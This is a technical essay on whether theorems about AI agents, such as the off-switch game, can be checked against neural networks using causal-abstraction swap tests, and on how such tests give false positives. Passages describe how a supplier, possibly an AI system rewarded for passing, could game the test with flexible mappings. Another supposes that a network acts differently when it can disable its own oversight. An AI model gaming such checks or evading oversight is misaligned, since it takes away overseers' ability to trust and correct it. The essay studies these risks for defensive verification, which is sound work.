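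Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Geiger and colleagues compare the world-model theorems to the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which also puts no restriction on the mapping. The world-model theorems don't specify how any of the relevant states appear in the agent.

So these theorems don't need causal abstraction to reach their conclusions. It is needed for the further claim that some part of the network holds the world model and that editing this part would change the network's plans accordingly. Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning can be circular, arguing that anyone who expects an agent to adapt sensibly when its world model is edited already assumes that it has a causal world model. Their objection is sound against an argument that takes this adaptation for granted, but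 it has less force against a swap experiment, which measures whether the agent adapts and could show that it doesn't.

### Theorems that assume internal structure

The off-switch theorem, as read here, has premises about the robot's belief and its comparison of options, so premise 3 has to cover both.

Premise 4 also limits which parts of the theorem's conclusion can transfer to network A. The theorem implies that the agent defers, and this part can transfer because the agent's choice is a variable in H. The theorem also implies that deferring is at least as good for the human as the alternatives. This part can't transfer because it depends on u and on the human's decision, which are facts about the world that no neuron in network A corresponds to.

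Suppose A's input gives p = 0.95 and c = 1, but acts that look like this one are good only half the time. A acts, as an agent with that belief would. On average the act is worth 0, while asking would have been worth 4. To transfer the claim about the human's benefit, we could add the human and the consequences of the act to the low-level model. Premise 3 would then require interventions on people and events, and we can't copy those between runs as we can activations. It would be easier to collect separate evidence on how accurate the network's beliefs are and how often humans err.

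If we could prove internal structure from behaviour alone, the swap tests might become unnecessary. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a forum post, describes a theorem of this kind, for which the researcher Thomas Kwa had offered a prize. The premise is that a system steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of states. The desired conclusion is that it very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability approaching 1 as the model's size or the optimisation power increases. According to the post, nobody had yet proved the theorem.

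### Theorems about training, successors and many environments

Even if someone proved that theorem, its "very likely" would describe a family of systems, while an applicability claim is about one network. Theorems about power-seeking have the same problem. *Convergence Towards World-Models* defines power-seeking as a tendency to move towards states with the potential for the best average outcome across a distribution of reward functions. A forward pass contains no such distribution. Even if 90% of the reward functions in the distribution favour keeping many options open, a particular network's goal, if it has one, could be among the other 10%. We would need evidence about how training selects goals before applying the theorem to that network.

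To get this evidence through causal abstraction, we would have to use the training process as the low-level model. Its variables would include the data, the reward and the weights after each step. An intervention would change the reward and repeat the training, so each test would require a whole training run, whereas a swap takes two forward passes.

Jørgensen and colleagues' result on when no agent can emerge also concerns changes to mechanisms, but it is easier to apply because it doesn't require an agent model of the network. Frozen weights meet its condition that the low-level mechanisms be independent, but researchers would still have to establish the other conditions.

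The forward pass contains only some of the variables that matter for theorems about self-modification. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself may estimate how good its successor would be, and an experimenter could find that estimate and swap it. But the successor's weights are not variables in the present network's forward pass, so a conclusion about what the successor will do fails premise 4.

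A theorem about all possible environments is easier to use when its conclusion, rather than its assumption, covers all of them. If the theorem shows that all agents in a class behave a certain way in every environment, they do so in the environment where we run the network. If the theorem instead assumes that the agent does well in all environments, tests in a few of them can't establish premise 2. A network also has a fixed input format, so we can't run it in environments that don't fit that format.

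### What a checkable claim must state

Before anyone runs a test, the person claiming that a theorem applies to a network should fix four things:

- **The high-level model.** It needs a function for every variable, including the utility. "An agent with beliefs" is too vague to test.
- **The mapping and its permitted class.** The definitions leave this choice open. Jørgensen and colleagues, for example, require only that the mapping respect the matching of variables, and hold that any further restrictions must come from the context.
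- **The interventions.** The claim should specify the set I and the distribution from which the tester will sample.
- **The error allowed.** This is the share of failed interventions, or the size of the mismatch, that would still count as support.

Here is a complete claim for the version of network A that mixes belief and cost. The high-level model has the variables p and c, computes the option values 20p − 10, 10p − c and 0, and chooses the option with the largest value. The permitted mappings are rotations of the layer's two neurons, and the proposed rotation gives 10p and c. The interventions swap either coordinate between random inputs with p from 0 to 1 and c from 0 to 5. The network may disagree with the agent on at most 1% of swaps, and 300 swaps in a row without a disagreement would support that limit with 95% confidence.

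The claim needs to specify the range of costs, because network C would pass a test that always set the cost to 1. It also needs to specify the class of mappings, because otherwise a failed test would only lead researchers to try a more elaborate mapping.

The theorem also helps rule out useless descriptions. *Research agenda*, a forum post about formalising abstractions of computations, applies a consistency condition much like the abstraction equation to each step of a computation. The full computation satisfies this condition, and so does an abstraction with a single state that never changes, but both are useless. The post therefore also requires a good abstraction to be as small as possible and to help predict something we care about.

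The five premises of an applicability claim exclude both of these abstractions. If H is the whole network, premise 3 holds automatically, but H has no variable labelled as a belief or a utility, so nobody can confirm premise 2 without further interpretation. If H has only one state, it has no variable for the agent's choice, and premise 4 fails.

### Finding a mapping and checking one

Checking the claim about network A takes 600 forward passes, two for each swap. Finding the mapping in a large network is much harder. If a variable occupies 8 of a layer's 4,096 neurons, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible groups, and allowing rotations makes the number of candidates infinite.

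A proof that a mapping exists may not help anyone find it. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues knew from their own theorem that certain mappings existed, but had great difficulty finding them in experiments, where even a reversible neural network with several layers couldn't learn them. *Research agenda* proposes defining good abstractions first and then developing efficient algorithms for finding them, which it describes as potentially very challenging in some situations.

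Showing that a theorem's agent model does not describe a network is harder still, because we have to rule out every mapping in the permitted class, either by exhaustive search or by proof. This matters when a safety case depends on a network not being a certain kind of agent.

### A supplier who wants the test to pass

Whoever proposes a mapping may have an interest in the result. A company may need a favourable report before it can release a model. An AI system that searches for mappings may have learned from training that passing the test earns a reward, whether or not the description is useful.

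The theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that such a supplier can succeed in principle with almost any capable network if the class of mappings is unrestricted. The checker should therefore choose the class and the distribution of interventions before seeing a proposal. The distribution can be public, but the checker should draw the pairs only after the supplier has submitted the mapping, so that the supplier cannot fit the mapping to the test.

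The test should also be stricter when a supplier can make repeated attempts. A mapping that fails on 1% of swaps has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. A supplier who can submit 50 such mappings, each tested on new pairs, has about a 92% chance that at least one will pass. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the checker should require 688 passes in a row.

The checker also has to inspect the high-level model. If a supplier proposed an agent with a constant utility, premise 2 would hold for any network, and the checker couldn't use the theorem's conclusion to tell safe networks from unsafe ones.

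With these precautions, the checker doesn't have to trust the supplier about the mapping. The result of a swap doesn't depend on who proposed it, so an untrusted AI system can do the compute-intensive search for a mapping while a short program that people can read runs the test. The test supports only the claim about interventions in I. A supplier who knows that the network behaves differently on some rare input has no reason to mention it, so the checker should choose I by studying where the network will run.

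## Features spread over many neurons and the freedom of the mapping

A checker who has to choose the class of permitted mappings in advance needs some idea of how networks store information. A test can miss a belief that the network has if the class is too narrow, or find a belief in almost any network if the class is too wide.

### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a noun is plural. A polysemantic neuron helps represent several unrelated features. The mixed version of network A was a mild case, in which each of the two neurons carried some of the belief and some of the cost, but a rotation could separate the two variables because there were as many neurons as variables.

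A layer can also represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two neurons represent three features, X, Y and Z, each present or absent. The network represents X with the direction (1, 0), Y with (−0.5, 0.87) and Z with (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with 0.

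If only X is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the read-outs for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and 0. If X and Y are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the read-outs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three are present, the directions cancel and all three read-outs are 0. So the scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together.

A mapping that gives each variable its own neurons can't describe this layer, because there are three variables and only two neurons. A rotation doesn't help, since it also yields two coordinates. Even a test of X alone goes wrong. Suppose the base input contains only Y, the source contains only X, and we copy the first neuron, which lies exactly along X's direction. The activations become (1, 0.87), with read-outs of 1 for X and 0.25 for Y. On a real input with both features, the two read-outs would be equal, so the swap has brought in X and erased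 much of Y.

An agent model has few variables and a language model's layer has thousands of neurons. The main problem in mapping between them is that the direction for a belief may overlap with the directions of many other features, so a swap also disturbs those features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers can read features out only linearly.

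Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition by converting a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), researchers have used them to find features in language models as specific as "words beginning with w". But this conversion is not an alignment map, which must keep the number of coordinates the same.

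### Three assumptions about encoding

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about how networks encode information, each of which suggests a class of alignment maps.

| Hypothesis | Where a network stores a variable | Alignment maps to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged bases | In its own group of neurons | None beyond the neurons themselves |
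| Linear representation | In a straight subspace, facing any direction | Rotations, or all invertible linear maps |
| Non-linear representation | In any curved or irregular shape | Any invertible function |

The evidence for privileged bases is mostly indirect. Some unusually large activations line up with single neurons, and Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that one neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. Polysemantic neurons are evidence against the hypothesis that features generally align with single neurons.

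The linear hypothesis has much more support. Networks rely heavily on linear operations, so later layers can easily read and change a feature that lies along a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also cites experiments in which single directions predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and in which moving activations along those directions changes the model's behaviour. But it calls the strong claim, that all features are linear, "almost certainly false" for transformers, the design behind most language models. The weak claim, that some features are linear, is well supported. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that evidence that one feature is linear doesn't justify the same conclusion about another, so experiments on sentiment don't show that a network represents the off-switch agent's belief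 linearly.

Some of the counterexamples cause more trouble for a swap test than others. Language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Distinguishing all seven days takes two coordinates, and a swap that copies both transfers the day intact. Sutter and colleagues count the circle as evidence against the linear hypothesis, but Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, whom they cite, would allow a feature to have several dimensions as long as it behaves linearly when added or scaled. Geiger and colleagues describe the multi-dimensional features found so far as linear, and know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

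Researchers have found clearer exceptions in small networks. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol had its own direction, and the symbol's position in the sequence determined how far the activations moved along that direction. Suppose a symbol adds 1 in first position and 0.1 in second. If it appears in both, the activations move 1.1 along its direction, and no rotation can put the two contributions in separate coordinates.

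Other results fall in between. Li and colleagues found a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by describing squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Work cited in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that refusal and truthfulness need several dimensions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the work closest to an agent's beliefs, studied how language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. The activations lie along curves, and the direction a probe must read rotates as the mean changes. Combining the curve for the mean with the curve for the spread did not reproduce the activations for both together. A swap that treats the mean and spread as independent straight directions could therefore produce a state unlike any the model normally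 reaches.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. One version might count two representations as the same only if a rotation turns one into the other, while another might allow any invertible linear map. Researchers whose tests permit "linear maps" should specify which maps they mean.

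### A mapping that does the network's work

If some variables are non-linear, one option is to allow any invertible function as the mapping. Network E, also built by hand, illustrates what this permits. It has the two neurons of network C, k₁ and k₂, which store only the decision, and two neurons that copy the input, h₁ = 10p and h₂ = c. Its scores depend only on k₁ and k₂, exactly as in C, so copying h₁ from another run never changes its choice.

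Now let K₁(h₁, h₂) be 1 when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 10, let K₂(h₁, h₂) be 1 when h₁ exceeds h₂, and let each be 0 otherwise. These are the rules that E uses to compute k₁ and k₂. An alignment map keeps h₁ and h₂ and replaces the other two neurons with

a₁ = k₁ − K₁(h₁, h₂) and a₂ = k₂ − K₂(h₁, h₂)

The map is invertible because adding K₁ and K₂ back recovers k₁ and k₂. On every ordinary run, a₁ and a₂ are both 0.

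We repeat the earlier swap with a base of p = 0.6 and c = 1, and a source of p = 0.95 and c = 0.2. The new coordinates (h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) are (6, 1, 0, 0) for the base and (9.5, 0.2, 0, 0) for the source. Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives (9.5, 1, 0, 0). To return to the original neurons, we add K₁(9.5, 1) = 1 to a₁ and K₂(9.5, 1) = 1 to a₂, so k₁ and k₂ become 1. The scores are 2 for acting, 1 for deferring and 0 for switching off, so the network acts, as the agent would.

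Apart from exact ties, E passes every such swap at costs below 5, giving an IIA of 100%. The network's output weights still don't use h₁. Instead, the alignment map computes the decision for the new belief and writes it into k₁ and k₂ when it maps back to the network's activations. The translation between the shortcut and comparison circuits worked the same way.

### Any algorithm, any capable network

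Sutter and colleagues prove that something similar is always possible under five assumptions about the network and the algorithm:

1. **The inputs are countable.** They can be listed one after another, like all finite strings of text or all images of a fixed size.
2. **Every layer keeps the inputs apart.** No two inputs produce the same activations in a layer.
3. **Every layer can still lead to every output.** For each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network choose it outright, without a tie.
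4. **The algorithm fits.** The network has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a compatible order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. **The network solves the task.** It gives the right output for every input.

The theorem is that any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network under some alignment map. The theorem holds for all interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs, including runs in which values were already swapped.

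The first assumption holds for text and images. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers satisfy the second with probability 1 if the weights are real numbers with unlimited precision. Network C violates the second assumption because it produces the same activations for many inputs, which is why no mapping could work for it. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although the evidence Sutter and colleagues cite suggests that it rarely does in practice. The fourth should be easy to satisfy when the network is large and the algorithm is small.

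The proof constructs the alignment map one layer at a time. For each layer that holds some of the algorithm's variables, it works as follows:

1. Take all the activation states that the layer can reach before anyone intervenes on it. There are countably many, so the map can give each a new list of coordinates in which every single coordinate identifies the state, as if a serial number appeared in each of them.
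2. Assign one coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables in that layer. Because the coordinate identifies the state, a lookup table can give the variable's value. The spare coordinates also identify the state, so no information is lost.
3. Consider a swap, which puts the source's serial number in one coordinate and leaves the base's in the others. If the two states differ, no ordinary run produces this combination, so the map is free to send it back to any unused activation state.
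4. Choose an activation state from which the rest of the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that there is one. Because the network is continuous, nearby states give the same output, so there are uncountably many to choose from and the map never has to use one twice.

This construction does not depend on how the network computes its answer. It also makes the location of a variable arbitrary, since every coordinate identifies the whole state and could represent the belief or the cost equally well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact transformations establish that two models agree under interventions, but not where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

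### Perfect scores on untrained networks

To test whether such mappings can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues ran DAS with three kinds of alignment map: one that keeps the original neurons, an orthogonal matrix, and a reversible network. A reversible network splits the activations into two halves and adds a function of one half to the other, a step that subtraction can undo. The alignment map for network E is a single step of this kind. The experimenters could make the map as complex as they liked by stacking such steps and training their functions.

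They started with the task of judging whether two pairs match, using a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer and the three high-level models from the original DAS experiments. With orthogonal maps, the scores for the models with one or both relations dropped sharply in the third layer, as before. With reversible networks as the maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The third-layer drop would suggest that the network computes the relations early and then combines them, but it appeared only with the orthogonal maps.

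The model that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues found no two identical hidden states among 1,280,000 random inputs, so the network had probably not lost the information. But in the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both relations were about 45 times closer together than the closest states that did not. The reversible network fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy but reached at most 55% on the full training set. It probably lacked the capacity to separate states that were so close together.

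A second task tested whether flexible maps could distinguish between algorithms. Given three pairs of items, the network must decide whether the items match within both the first and second pairs, or within both the second and third. One algorithm checks the two combinations separately. The other checks the second pair once and then checks whether either of the remaining pairs matches. With linear maps, the second algorithm scored higher, particularly in later layers, but with non-linear maps both algorithms scored almost perfectly.

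Untrained networks gave the most worrying results. On the original task of comparing pairs, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, which can only guess the answers. This was the best of five runs, but it is still well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network violates the fifth assumption. The proof suggests why a high score is possible anyway. The fifth assumption is needed for runs without a swap, where the map can't change the output. IIA counts only runs with a swap, where the map can send the activations to values that produce the right answer.

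Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the indirect object identification task, in which a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then one gives something to the other. The language model has to name the recipient. The high-level model has one yes-or-no variable for the order in which the names appear, and the swaps targeted the middle layer.

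| Pythia model | Learns the task in training | IIA before training, non-linear map | IIA after training, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31M and 70M | No | Near-perfect | Lower, but still aligned |
| 160M and 410M | Yes | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |

The trained 31M and 70M models align less well than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models stretch out along a few directions, which makes information harder for the map to extract. The 410M model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored near-perfectly at every step they examined, including step 0. Scores for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

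Every map they tried failed on one of the five versions of the 410M model with different random seeds, even though that version had learned the task. They had little computing power for tuning and suspect that the problem was in how the map was trained.

### Clocks, rocks and programs

Philosophers had worried about this kind of result for decades. Geiger and colleagues recount how Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) criticized theories of implementation that require only a mapping from a physical system's successive states to a program's. Putnam and Searle argued that such theories are trivial, since almost any physical system would implement almost any computation.

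If we can choose the mapping freely, even a clock can count as running a program that reads p, compares the options and then defers. We label the clock's state at one o'clock "reading p", its state at two o'clock "comparing" and its state at three o'clock "deferring". But this mapping covers only one run. If p were 0.95, the program would have to act, while the clock would go through the same states.

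David Chalmers answered such arguments by requiring that the causal relations among a system's parts mirror the algorithm's. This requires a separate part for each component of the program's state. The clock fails because no part of it corresponds to p in such a way that changing that part would change the final state. A swap test checks the same requirement experimentally.

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues meets this demand but doesn't restore the intuition behind it. After the translation, each variable has its own coordinate, and changing that coordinate has the effect that the algorithm predicts. But the alignment map creates these coordinates, and we can design it after seeing both the network and the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones. In another respect it is weaker, because it applies only to networks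 that meet its assumptions, which include solving the task, and a clock doesn't solve it.

The theorem makes premise 3, that the agent model is a causal abstraction of the network, much less useful for an applicability claim. If an unrestricted mapping satisfies this premise, we can use the theorem about agents to predict what the network will do on every intervention in the tested set. But we already knew what it does on ordinary inputs, because the mapping can exist only if the network matches the agent's behaviour. On swaps, the result depends on what the mapping writes into the network. We looked inside the network to predict its behaviour in untested circumstances, and an arbitrary mapping doesn't help with that.

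### Existence and generalisation

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a mapping exists. It doesn't guarantee that a search could find the mapping from limited data, or that a mapping fitted to some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

Their experiment with new names supports the reply. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the sentences used to train the map. When they used completely different names for training and testing, the results for the 410M model changed:

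| 410M model, tested on new names | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear map | No alignment found | Perfect |
| Linear map | No alignment found | Reasonably high |

The map for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names. The trained model has a representation of name order that works for any name, and both kinds of map could use it. Holding out whole categories of input is therefore a much better test than holding out random examples.

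The difficulty of learning the mappings, which Geiger and colleagues emphasise, is a weaker defence. Reversible networks failed on only one of the three high-level models for the pair task. Better searches would presumably succeed more often, and a supplier who wants to pass a test has reason to run them.

Testing on held-out inputs also can't expose a mapping that computes the answer instead of memorising it. Network E's alignment map contains the exact decision rule for costs below 5, so it works on every belief and cost in that range, however few we used to find it. But at a cost of 6 with p = 0.45, E acts, as C does, while the agent switches off, and no held-out test at low costs would reveal this. Anyone claiming that the theorem applies to a network still has to show that the held-out inputs differ from the training inputs in the ways that matter for the theorem, and the dangerous cases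 may be the ones that nobody can include in the test.

### Fixing the class in advance

Another reply is to restrict the class of mappings before the search begins. Allowing only rotations rules out the construction in the proof, and also E's alignment map, because no rotation can compute a threshold. The score is then better evidence about the network, because the map can contribute less to it.

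This restriction makes the test depend on an assumption about how the network encodes information. If a network stores its belief along a curve, a search over rotations may find nothing, and the writer of a safety case might wrongly treat that failure as proof that the network isn't an agent. If the test instead allows every invertible function, the theorem guarantees a mapping for any network that meets its assumptions, so a claim that no mapping exists would be false for any such network, whatever it was like inside.

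Intermediate classes of maps raise the question of how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Suppose a rotation scores 90% and a small reversible network scores 99%. The extra 9 points might come from a belief whose representation is slightly curved, or from the map doing more of the computation. Researchers faced the same question with probes, since a complex probe can memorise a variable that the network doesn't represent in any usable form. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions, but Sutter and colleagues report that none of this settled the debate.

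As a control, an experimenter could run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If a class of maps scores near 100% on both copies, as the non-linear maps did on the 410M model, its score on the trained copy is no evidence of learned structure. A lower score on the untrained copy doesn't prove that the class is reliable, however. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes achieved an IIA higher than the network's own accuracy, so linear maps may also learn part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations can also fit spurious features by exploiting a neuron that plays no causal role. The next section discusses such cases.

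Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to restrict the map, and allowing only linear functions if there is reason to think that a feature is linear. They leaned towards the linear hypothesis because the scores of linear maps tracked the model's accuracy during training, but they admit that they couldn't formalize this intuition. Applying their advice to an agent's belief would first require independent evidence of how the network encodes it, and most of the tools for gathering that evidence already rely on assumptions about the encoding.

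### Prediction as the standard

Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour on untested inputs. To predict well, the algorithm must use parts "native to how the system works", so that the network can feed an open-ended range of new inputs into the same variables.

They also offer a reason to expect such parts in trained networks. People look for short, general algorithms when they explain how to solve a task, and learning systems seem to favour compact solutions too. Some evidence suggests that as networks begin to generalise, algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers. An untrained network has had no pressure towards compact solutions, which fits its failure on new names.

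This standard suits an applicability claim better than a fixed rule about linearity, because the choice of class can be tested against evidence. If a mapping fitted at costs below 5 correctly predicts what a network will do at a cost of 6, that counts in its favour. Network A's mapping would pass this test and network E's would fail. The right restriction may vary between systems and tasks, so a class that works for one model may not suit the next.

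Predictions can only support a claim where someone can check them. A network might use a simple belief variable in every situation researchers can create and a different rule in situations they can't, such as when it has a chance to disable its own oversight. Two mappings could also predict equally well on all the available tests and disagree about those situations. A theorem about agents is most useful where direct tests are impossible, so anyone applying it there has to argue that the network will keep using the same variables. Neither a high IIA nor a good record of predictions proves that it will.

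## Descriptions that pass the test and are still wrong

Network E's alignment map computed a decision and wrote it into the network, which a rotation can't do. But even a swap along a single straight direction can produce the right output by a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. This can happen when the direction combines two unrelated directions, one along which the activations differ between inputs and one that changes the output.

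### A silent route through three neurons

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a tiny network that copies its input. From x it computes h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries x to the output. They call h₁ causally disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. They call h₂ dormant because it is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output.

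Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ adds 2 to each of these neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output equals the source input for every pair of inputs, so the direction passes every swap test for "the value of x". Yet the swap works only by using the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to change h₂, which is normally 0 for every input.

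They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the task of naming the recipient of a gift. Earlier work had found that some components detect the position of the repeated name and write it to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and that later components read it from there. One feed-forward layer between these components did not contribute significantly to the task.

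Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in that layer and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the weights reading it map to zero, and swapped activations along what was left. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons and its output weights reduce them to 768 numbers, so these weights map at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions to zero.

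| What the swap replaces | Reduction in the score gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The score gap is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, and a reduction above 100% reverses it. Replacing the whole feed-forward layer has no useful effect, but replacing a single direction inside it closes almost half the gap. Removing the ignored part of that direction eliminates most of the effect, as the toy example suggests. The effect of the residual stream direction barely depends on its ignored part.

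They expect such directions in any feed-forward layer between two components that exchange information. Their account may also explain why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing a layer that doesn't store it, since the edit could activate a dormant pathway instead of changing the stored fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They applied the same decomposition to h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network, and split it into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a swap along the second part alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction would also count as an illusion under the test.

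That calculation depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, because they swap along the line it spans. The swapped state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would strengthen the objection, but in this network it removes it. The toy network still can't show whether the test works, because the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. Both candidates pass because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer and each has a component along it.

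In their reply, Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on the calculation. A network's inputs produce activations in only part of the space, and that part need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. A genuine variable can therefore vary partly along ignored directions, so overlap with them doesn't prove that a variable is spurious. Wu and colleagues add that the toy network computes something like x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda concede that a rotation of its hidden layer makes the illusory direction the faithful one, but they argue that in a real language model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

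The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since the model gets 91.6% of the answers right and DAS has reached about 85% on another task. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the score gap because several components usually share a signal, and three components that each closed half the gap would together change the answer. Either way, 4.2% would be far too low to support an applicability claim, so a false variable with a high score would be more dangerous.

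### States that arise only under intervention

In the toy network every ordinary hidden state has the form (x, 0, x), so no input produces (3, 2, 1). In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues show that interventions often produce such states. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. If the source state is (r, 0) and the base state is (0, r), copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. The team also found divergence from natural states in all three standard methods they tested, including DAS on a large language model.

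Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, or if those layers depend only on the sign of a variable and the sign hasn't changed. It is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway. In one small circuit, the score for class A is the sum of three neurons. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or the second neuron, and no ordinary input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B inputs activates only the third neuron, and the circuit outputs "A". An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the added vector carries the signal the network normally uses for A.

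The same intervention can also cause a change that appears only in other contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context variable to the circuit, the altered state still gave "A" while the variable was below 0.75, but gave a third class above that. Without the intervention, no value below 1 would have produced the third class. A test in one context would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

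To reduce divergence, they added a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each swapped state towards the average natural state with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced divergence without lowering IIA, as long as the term's weight was small. They stress that this only lowers the risk of hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence.

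*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) made that question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behave as before. Switching a pathway off after a swap shows whether the swap depended on it. The main tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are".

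Distance from natural states was a poor way to detect false successes, meaning those that came through a planted pathway. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a false success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes were, if anything, closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

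When DAS was trained on models with planted pathways that push some neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task went through those pathways. When it was barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways.

The paper's own detector forces neurons downstream of the swap to stay within the range they have on ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 or more when pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better on some tasks but scored at chance on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

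In the unmodified models, the detector found that at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps relied on out-of-range activity. But with a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the verb task did, although Liu and Chen call these only candidates. The low rates are only limited reassurance, because the detector can miss false successes when neurons stay within their range. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of false successes when neurons left their range, and at most 2.6% when they didn't.

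### Parasite features

A false variable can pass the test even if the intervention doesn't activate a normally silent route. In *Parasite Features*, Denis Sutter, Qing Yao and colleagues describe a language model with one added neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing weights, so it doesn't change the model's behavior. An existing direction in the model determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two so that swapping the subject's gender appears to change the verb's number, although the model never uses gender for this. They call such an apparent variable a parasite feature.

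Their theorem concerns algorithms with one yes-or-no variable. One rule computes the variable from the input, and another computes the output from the variable and the input. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some invertible linear map if three conditions hold:

1. **Steerability.** Some direction in the layer controls the output. States beyond a threshold δ_steer along it give the output for "yes", and states below −δ_steer give the output for "no".
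2. **Discrimination.** Some direction separates the inputs. "Yes" inputs lie above δ_disc along it and "no" inputs lie below −δ_disc.
3. **Sufficient separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and ε_gap/ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc).

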